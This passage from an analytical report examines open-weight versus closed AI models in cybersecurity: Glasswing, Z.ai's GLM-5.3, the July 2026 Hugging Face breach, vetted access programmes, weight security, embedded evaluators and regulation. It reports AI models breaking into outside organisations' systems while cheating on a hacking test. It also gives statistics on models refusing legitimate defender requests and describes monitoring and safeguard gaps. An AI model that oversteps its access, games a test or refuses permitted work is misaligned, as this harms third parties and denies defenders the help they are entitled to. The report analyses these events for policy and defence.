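Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released its weights around 28 August. Counting from 7 April, Glasswing's first members had about 143 days before anyone could download a model that came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Many launch partners had a few weeks more because they had started before Glasswing was announced. The organisations that joined on 2 June had at most 87 days, slightly less than the usual 90 days for fixing a single reported bug.

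The result fits AISI's estimated gap of 4 to 7 months, but the head start was shorter than Anthropic seems to have planned for. In June the company expected "many other AI companies" to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but the first such open-weight model arrived in under three. The forecast may still prove right, since it was about many companies, but defenders need to worry more about the first such release than the average one.

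These figures apply to attackers who depend on models that anyone can get. A government or company with a strong model of its own may have lagged much less. The Chinese security firm 360 said in June that its system for finding vulnerabilities had matched Mythos, according to Baptista and Chen. The selected defenders have also had newer models since then, and in October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of a wider programme for vetted security professionals.

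Fasano and colleagues credit Glasswing with giving defenders a head start, but the 10,000 vulnerabilities they cite had been found, not necessarily fixed. When GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic knew of 421 patches for the open-source bugs it had reported, out of 26,153 candidates. Any bug discovered after 30 May was still within its 90-day period. So for open-source software, much of the head start went to checking reports and waiting for maintainers. Companies that could repair their own products, as Mozilla did, probably benefited far more.

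### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai borrowed part of Glasswing's design for its release of GLM-5.3. It gave the model to selected launch partners first and held back the weights while it finished security tests and strengthened the safeguards. It also promised, under the name Open Source Shield, to audit some open-source projects and give their maintainers access for defensive work. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before.

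The delay was about a tenth as long as Glasswing's head start, and about as long as maintainers took on average to patch one serious bug found by Mythos Preview. That may be enough time to finish testing a model, but it's far too short for the software industry to prepare for one. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but according to Axios, the company acknowledged that it couldn't enforce this restriction on anyone who runs a downloaded copy.

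Z.ai went ahead anyway, arguing that maintainers and small security teams shouldn't have to depend on a few closed companies for their tools. Once the weights were public, maintainers whom neither company had selected could scan their projects without applying to anyone, if they had the hardware. The evidence from curl suggests that scanning is the smaller part of the problem, since maintainers would still have to fix what they found.

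Z.ai published a disclosure ledger on the day it announced GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the ledger covers 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Comparing it with Anthropic's list could eventually show how much the head start helped. If the lists share many bugs, defenders in Glasswing fixed bugs that attackers could have found with GLM-5.3. If they share few, defenders spent those months mostly fixing bugs other than the ones GLM-5.3 was about to expose. For now, outsiders can compare only the entries that Anthropic has revealed.

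## When defenders are refused: the Hugging Face breach

Most defenders were never part of Glasswing, so they rely on the closed models that companies sell to everyone, with the safeguards on. In July 2026, those safeguards blocked investigators at Hugging Face who were trying to work out what an intruder had done to their systems.

### The break-in and the investigation

Over the weekend of 11 July, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the production systems that run Hugging Face's public service. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in with a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems. The company's own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the break-in from several signals taken together.

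The staff closed the holes and revoked the credentials, but they also needed to know what the agent had touched. Much of their log of more than 17,000 events was misleading. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem for the Cloud Security Alliance, explained on the SANS training institute's website that the agent had scattered code from a benchmark around the systems. The staff couldn't tell this code from real rootkits, hidden programs that keep an attacker in control. They rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean copies.

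The investigators first sent the log to leading closed models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. A DeepLearning.AI news item, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Agents built on the model went through the whole log, reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a fuller timeline covering about 17,600 actions, according to which GLM-5.2 also helped decipher most of the code the attacking agent had encrypted. The only customer content the attacking agent had opened was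 five datasets, apparently related to the benchmark.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) both report that Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face mentions GLM-5.2 only for the analysis afterwards and doesn't say which model its monitoring system used.

### Who noticed, and when

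Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the attack while trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and left off the classifiers it runs on its public service.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
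|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity during a test, and staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff take a compromised internal system offline; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having stopped the intrusion, discloses it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own side |
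| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity with the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI's security team found the activity independently, but only three days after the victim published an account of it. The company admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that its production safeguards would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI could have caught its own models had it applied those safeguards to its tests.

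This is a clear case of an outsider catching a closed company's failure, but Hugging Face caught it because it was the victim, and access to weights played no part. One of the models was an internal prototype that nobody outside OpenAI could have examined. Hugging Face also couldn't tell from its own logs whether it was facing an open-weight model or a hosted one with its safeguards defeated, which could be determined only from OpenAI's records.

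The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests, and on 30 July it reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks and kept many research projects on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Neither company had announced such a search or pause before an outsider reported a break-in.

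### Why a responder looks like an attacker

A model receives almost identical text from an attacker who writes a command to steal passwords and an investigator who copies that command from a log. The two cases differ in who owns the system and whether the attack has already happened, and a filter can't check either from the request alone.

The problem also affects much more ordinary work. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to scan a private codebase for common security holes, which could be routine testing or the first step of a break-in. It proposes that developers weigh five properties of a request, including how much it would contribute to an attack and how often legitimate users are likely to make it. This could reduce refusals of common requests like code scanning. It would probably help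 less with a log full of working attack code, which could do a lot of harm and most users never need to send.

Users can explain that they are defenders, but attackers can say the same, as the Chinese spies did in 2025. A model that rejects such claims to avoid helping liars also obstructs honest people.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate requests. It studied 2,390 exchanges from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests, counting evasive answers and answers too general to be useful as refusals.

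| Requests from the competition | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system's defences | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |
| All requests that mentioned authorisation | 21.8% |
| All requests that did not | 11.6% |

Models refused more often when a request included a statement such as "I'm on the blue team", the usual name for the defenders. When the researchers reworded refused requests to leave such statements out, the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. Some of that drop may be chance, since a model can answer on a second try what it refused on the first, but there is no sign that an honest explanation helped.

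Refusals disrupt an agent more than a person, who can rephrase a question. If an automated investigation needed ten answers in a row, and each request had an 18.9 per cent chance of being refused, it would finish without a refusal only about 12 per cent of the time. Real refusals tend to cluster, so the true figure would differ, but even a modest refusal rate can stop a long task.

The exact percentages are out of date because the three models in the study came from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent of requests, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6 per cent. Open-weight models can refuse defenders too, although whoever runs one can remove the refusals. The zero refusal rate for log analysis seems at odds with Hugging Face's experience. One likely reason is that students asked about ordinary logs, while Hugging Face's were full of live attack code.

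Evidence on newer models is thinner and comes mostly from individual users and the companies. In April 2026 the security researcher Graham Helton asked Claude to look for interesting patterns in the new settings of git, a common tool for managing code, and was blocked. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) links the block to the stricter safeguards that arrived with Opus 4.7. A practitioner named Krell told SC Media in July that he still used Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom never ask about malware, so the rate for incident responders could be far higher.

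Anthropic loosened these safeguards on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. Some users could expect roughly 60 per cent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting cautiously and meant to improve, so the breach may have added urgency but didn't prompt the change. The company still deliberately blocks some harmless security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1's safeguards trigger more readily than those of the less capable Opus 5 because its stronger hacking skills call for a wider safety margin.

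Loosening the model's own judgement also has a drawback. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, so someone has to check those claims outside the conversation.

### How vetted access works

Anthropic and OpenAI now both relax the hacking safeguards on a security professional's account once that person proves who they are and what they do. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and gained further tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It is now called Daybreak. Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program in April and reorganised it into three tiers on 6 October. The table gives the terms that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*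 (2026) and OpenAI's help page set out in the autumn.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Two weeks, but currently longer |
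| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | The riskiest authorised testing | None; the US government takes part in the review |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | None given |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing, with specialised hacking models | None given |

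Individuals who apply to Anthropic show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls. They must, for example, replace API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. Red Team applicants also need evidence of their work, such as professional certifications or credit for finding a published vulnerability.

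Both companies warn that some refusals will continue even after approval, and on many accounts an administrator has to switch the access on. OpenAI's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, but leaves the standard safeguards in place on the company's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

The rules leave out some people who do legitimate work. Anthropic excludes users of its free plan and most customers who reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. Independent researchers can't get beyond the lowest tier at Anthropic or OpenAI. A new testing firm may lack the track record that Anthropic asks for. A firm in Anthropic's programme needs separate approval to use its access for customers, which takes about a week. OpenAI lets members examine other people's systems with explicit permission, but they can't offer the access to customers or build it into a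 customer service. These limits on client work could matter most in an emergency, because many victims have no response team and hire one.

### Whether it would have helped Hugging Face

Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, made a similar point in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. She blamed the lack of a verified route for responders, not the guardrails.

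Earlier versions of these routes existed in July. OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access only after the breach. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* confirms that the company's programme covered Opus and Sonnet models at the time, but not yet Fable or Mythos. Approval might have let Hugging Face use Opus on its logs, but not Fable, which it also tried.

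It would have needed that approval in advance. Before the October changes, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within two business days. The intrusion ended on a Monday, so an application sent that day might have had no answer until Wednesday, while GLM-5.2 finished the analysis in hours. Lee tells security chiefs that "an exception process is not a fallback" and advises them to test a capable open-weight model before they need one. This advice is convincing for an organisation that waits until an attack to apply, but less so for one that joins early and tests its access on old attack logs.

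Even with early approval, Hugging Face would have had to send its data outside the company. The logs contained working credentials, and anyone who obtained them could have used any that Hugging Face had not yet revoked. With GLM-5.2, nothing left Hugging Face's machines. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data to watch for misuse. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control, which would narrow the difference.

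Nobody can take away a local copy during an emergency, either. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access if it sees a violation, and governments can intervene too. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders protested when a US order cut off Anthropic's strongest models in June. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that during an incident a company can't have its tools refuse to examine attack code or have its account flagged. His business depends on open models, but the risk he describes is real.

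### How far the case supports open release

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng (2026), the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, called the breach a clear example of why open models "make cyber defense easier and thus increase safety".

The case supports the first half of that sentence. A real victim needed help, the closed models it tried refused, and an open-weight model helped. Whether open models increase safety overall also depends on how much they help attackers, and this breach provides no evidence on that because the attacking models were closed. An attacker could, though, use a private copy of GLM-5.2 with as little interference as Hugging Face did.

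GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking, yet it was good enough to read attack logs. Hugging Face's success is therefore a good reason to keep models of that standard available to defenders, but a much weaker reason to release the newer GLM-5.3, whose main advance was in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Defenders might need the stronger model against a more sophisticated attack, but the July breach didn't test that.

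David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, used the breach to argue for looser safeguards on closed models. He saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without trouble. That seems right for reading logs, since a refusal does little to stop an attacker who can download a model that does the job just as well. But the argument doesn't extend to building exploits, because the best closed models were well ahead of GLM-5.2 at that task, and dropping their safeguards would have given attackers new capabilities.

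Hugging Face's recommendation is narrower than Ng's or Sacks's. It advises defenders to choose a capable model that they can run on their own machines, and to check it before an incident. Kelley would keep such a model as a backup to hosted ones, not a substitute. A small company may not be able to afford the hardware for a model as large as GLM-5.2, so arranging an account with verified access in advance may be more realistic.

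## Incentives, outside checks and rules

Most of the companies arguing about open models sell AI or something that AI needs, and many would profit from the rules they recommend.

### Who profits

OpenAI and Anthropic charge for each use of their closed models, so a good open-weight model can take customers from them. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that heavy users eventually save money by running a model on their own hardware, and it thinks this point is nearer than people assume for simpler work. Axios reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that David Sacks and other critics fear regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety end up protecting the largest companies from competitors.

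Nvidia, Microsoft and Hugging Face gain when open models spread, no matter who trained them. A customer who stops paying Anthropic and runs an open-weight model instead still needs chips, which Nvidia sells and Microsoft rents out. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Microsoft and Nvidia also stand to gain from closed models, since they announced in November 2025 that they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic between them.

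A company's position on open models can change with its business. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, says that Meta once promoted open models as a way to "control our own destiny". By then Meta was suggesting that it might keep its strongest models closed, and cited "novel safety concerns". OpenAI had just released its open model gpt-oss, two days before its stronger closed model, GPT-5. Both companies may have been sincere about safety, but outsiders can't tell, because keeping the strongest models closed was both the cautious and the profitable choice.

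### When an interest matters

An argument can be true even when the person making it profits from it. Amodei's point that nobody can recall published weights is true, and so is the July letter's point that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

A speaker's interest in being believed matters more when listeners can't check the claim. Anyone with the hardware can check what Anthropic says about GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits, but Anthropic owns the records that would best test what it says about its own safeguards. Anthropic profits if people believe either claim, but the first deserves more confidence because outsiders can check it.

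The same standard applies to those who favor a wide community. If such a community makes models safer, someone should be able to count the flaws it has found in open-weight models and the fixes people then adopted. Nvidia and Microsoft could easily pay for an independent count.

A company's support for rules that would bind it too is another clue to its sincerity. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. Weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. This is only slight evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because a rule that costs Anthropic money may cost a smaller rival proportionally more.

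### A few owners, or nobody in charge

One argument for openness doesn't depend on how well closed companies catch misuse. If the best models become necessary for ordinary work and only a few companies control them, those companies decide who may use them, for what purposes and at what price. The AI Frontiers commentary calls this "digital feudalism", in which everyone else has to rent their tools.

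A company that monitors its customers decides what counts as misuse, and nobody monitors the company as closely. If an executive, or a government with influence over the company, used the company's strongest model for surveillance or propaganda, the staff who normally investigate misuse might have no power to stop it. An open-weight model of similar strength would give the targets a tool that the company couldn't take away, though it would not prevent the abuse.

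Openness spreads this power less widely than it may seem, because very few companies can afford to train such a model. The commentary concedes that perhaps only firms with other lucrative businesses will give away their best models, and perhaps only for a time. If Z.ai stopped publishing weights, its users would keep GLM-5.3, but it would soon be outdated.

The usual reply is that nobody in a diffuse community can be held responsible. Suppose one person removes the refusals from an open-weight model, another posts the altered copy and a third uses it to run scams. The developer can say that it neither made the change nor saw the scams, and the three people may be anonymous. Even the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped to write, warns that open models can spread "beyond any central point that can take accountability". Licences are hard to enforce. *Beyond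 the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models, which the licence forbade. Mishcon de Reya says that no precedent settles whether a developer is negligent if its open-weight model later enables a large attack.

The reply is right about copies but goes too far if it means that nobody is responsible for an open release. Z.ai and Moonshot AI are known companies that chose to publish, and a law could hold them responsible for that choice. A closed company can be held responsible for much longer, but only if someone has the power to do so.

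### Closed weights can be stolen

The case for keeping models closed depends on them staying closed. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on how well OpenAI and Anthropic protect their weights, using RAND's five-level scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both companies are at or just below level 3. A company at that level can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers.

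Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had written that its safeguards didn't cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers using new chains of zero-day exploits. It added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. Anthropic's account is better evidence than the anonymous sources' rating, since it comes from people who know the systems and had no obvious reason to make them sound weak.

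Better protection could also delay work on new models, as Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, listed some of the steps this would require: isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and limiting what employees can access. A company racing its rivals therefore has a reason to put these steps off. Attackers may not need a government's resources to get started. In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Getting into a company's systems is only a first step towards copying its weights, but a government could assign far more people to the task.

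The risk grows with the number of companies and years. If each of five companies had a 10 per cent chance of losing its best model's weights in a given year, the chance of at least one loss that year would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Over three years it would be about 79 per cent. The 10 per cent is only an illustration, and nobody outside the companies could estimate the real figure well.

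Theft is still different from publication, because a spy agency that steals a model will probably keep it secret, so one more government has it but ordinary criminals don't. An open release gives it to both on the same day. A leak onto the public internet, like LLaMA's, is as bad as a release, and nobody has prepared for it. Keeping a model closed therefore protects much less against governments than against criminals. Mishcon de Reya similarly concludes that closed weights "may buy time" without changing the long-term outcome.

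The record so far supports that conclusion, though theft has had little to do with it. Z.ai trained a model that came close to Mythos Preview in under five months without needing to steal it, so rivals can catch up even if every company's security is perfect.

### Letting evaluators inside

A company can let selected outsiders see information that it won't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of what the company knows about its safety would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving staff of METR, the non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six evaluators had moved in and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive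 findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

These terms are much better than the earlier ones. Five days later METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had begun under the old arrangement. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to go on. Anthropic didn't block the review or cut any part of it, but it could have done either, so readers had to rely on its goodwill.

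In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research gives a good reason for access this deep. Outside evaluators usually see a model shortly before release, which is too late to catch a failure during development, like the Hugging Face breach.

The new terms were put to a difficult test on 5 November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't judge whether it supports the conclusions.

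A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December because the missing material could help other developers move faster, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy might justify not publishing the material, but didn't justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. His request seems reasonable, because a confidential copy would help Anthropic's rivals only if it leaked. Having an identifiable company to question also has limits, since the committee knew whom to ask and still didn't get the full report.

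OpenAI announced its own programme in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, whose terms differ.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and training records | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
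| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks with a handful of models | No publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Its researchers work inside OpenAI | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

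Apollo Research can criticise these terms because its agreement with OpenAI lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may say so.

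Apollo has already used its right to complain. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo considers these limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to give Transluce more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

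The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap. If Transluce found that an unreleased prototype was prone to breaking into other companies' systems, it could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

Some critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic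 can revoke any authority METR has.

Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the access. The lack of a veto answers part of his criticism, but his point about authority still holds. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, whom a bank can't remove, METR is at Anthropic at the company's invitation.

Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluation. An evaluator that supports open models would be hard to accuse of going easy on a closed company. But it might be tempted to exaggerate its findings, so it would need to show its evidence.

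The four OpenAI assessments examine how models behave during training and inside the company, not how customers misuse them. The models' behavior is worth checking, especially after July, but the assessments don't measure how many scammers and spies OpenAI fails to notice. Similar access could help measure that, if a company agreed to it or a law required it.

### Opening a model in stages

The choice between open and closed can also depend on the model. Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework sorts models into three zones by the risk that remains after testing. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model, as long as the risk stays acceptable even if someone alters the model to do harm. A yellow-zone model needs a restricted or gradual release, for example to vetted researchers first or through a hosted service. A developer should hold back a red-zone model.

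How much testing a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that beats them needs the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, while one that is well behind needs only simplified checks. This keeps the burden of intensive testing off the small developers who make most open-weight models, but it relies on testers noticing when a model is unexpectedly good at one dangerous task.

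A staged release stops offering protection once the weights are public. According to the framework, an open release reaches all four of its categories of user at once: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups. If a model turns out after release to belong in the red zone, the developer can only warn others and help them prepare.

The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access done well. Z.ai developed the model, co-wrote the framework and decided when the weights were ready to publish, so the example mostly shows how the company judged itself. More broadly, Özcan and colleagues write that without common standards, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, so the least cautious developer in effect decides for everyone.

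### The same tests for open and closed models

Mandatory tests like those Amodei proposes would take part of this decision away from developers. The AI Frontiers commentary, which argues for openness at the frontier, would accept something similar "if necessary". Developers would get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with bodies such as CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute, and record why they decided to publish. The two proposals differ mainly in what happens after a bad result. Amodei would let test evidence stop a release, while the commentary would allow a restriction only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less restrictive measures can't reduce.

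The same test result can lead to different decisions for closed and open-weight models, because a closed model keeps safeguards that an open-weight one loses. A rule that sets the same terms for both would therefore stop more open releases than closed ones. This is fair if the extra risk is real, but it helps explain why companies that publish weights distrust such rules.

Testing also burdens smaller developers more, since a $1 million test adds 0.1% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 20% to that of a $5 million one. Mishcon de Reya reports that Anthropic would exempt smaller developers, and thinks this is the right structure, provided AI companies don't set the thresholds alone. But an exemption based on size would let through a very capable model that a small company built cheaply, whereas a rule based on capability would cover it.

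Voluntary testing leaves the choice to the company. In September, about six weeks after Amodei called for mandatory tests, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. This refusal weakens the case for relying on goodwill, although a company can consistently want a rule for everyone and refuse to go first. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories.

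### What governments have done

American policy on open-weight models began with monitoring. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and benefits, and be ready to act. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 closely resemble the monitoring the NTIA recommended, although these models are far stronger than those of 2024.

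In June 2026 the US government went beyond monitoring and acted to restrict closed models. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which recounts these events, describes the result as licensing in practice.

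Both camps can cite the withdrawal. It shows that a government can stop the use of a closed model within days, which nobody could do with GLM-5.3. It also shows that customers who depend on a closed model can lose it through a decision they had no part in. The public can't easily judge whether the government used this power well. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

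The European Union's AI Act exempts developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from some of the required documentation. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk, whether open or closed, must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises that open models are hard to monitor after release, and so emphasises safeguards before release and warnings to businesses that build on the model. The AI Frontiers commentary calls such thresholds a "regulatory cliff", because a developer just above the threshold faces uncertain liability and has no clear way to comply.

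Britain has less law to apply. The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists what the country lacks, including legal powers to access models, independent checks on safety claims, a power to stop dangerous activity, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

These rules and proposals place their trust in different people.

| Rule or proposal | Who looks for danger before release | Who looks for misuse afterwards |
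|---|---|---|
| NTIA's advice, 2024 | Nobody has to | The government, using outside evidence |
| US voluntary framework, 2026 | The government, if the company agrees | The company, if it hosts the model |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | The developer, under a regulator's supervision | The developer, as far as it can see |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai's zones | The developer and, for stronger models, outside auditors | Hosting sites, users and the developer, from indirect signs |
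| Amodei's proposed law | The developer and outside testers | The company, with evaluators on site |

Tests before release can show how a model might be misused, but not who later misuses it. For closed models, most of these arrangements leave the search for misusers to the company that profits from the model. For open-weight models, they rely on people who see only a small part of how the models are used, such as the staff of a website that hosts altered copies. National rules also have limited reach. The strongest open-weight models come from China, where Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the rules for generative AI covered open and closed models but dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. An American testing law could govern what American companies release or host, but it couldn't stop Z.ai from publishing its next model in Beijing, or a criminal elsewhere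 from downloading it.
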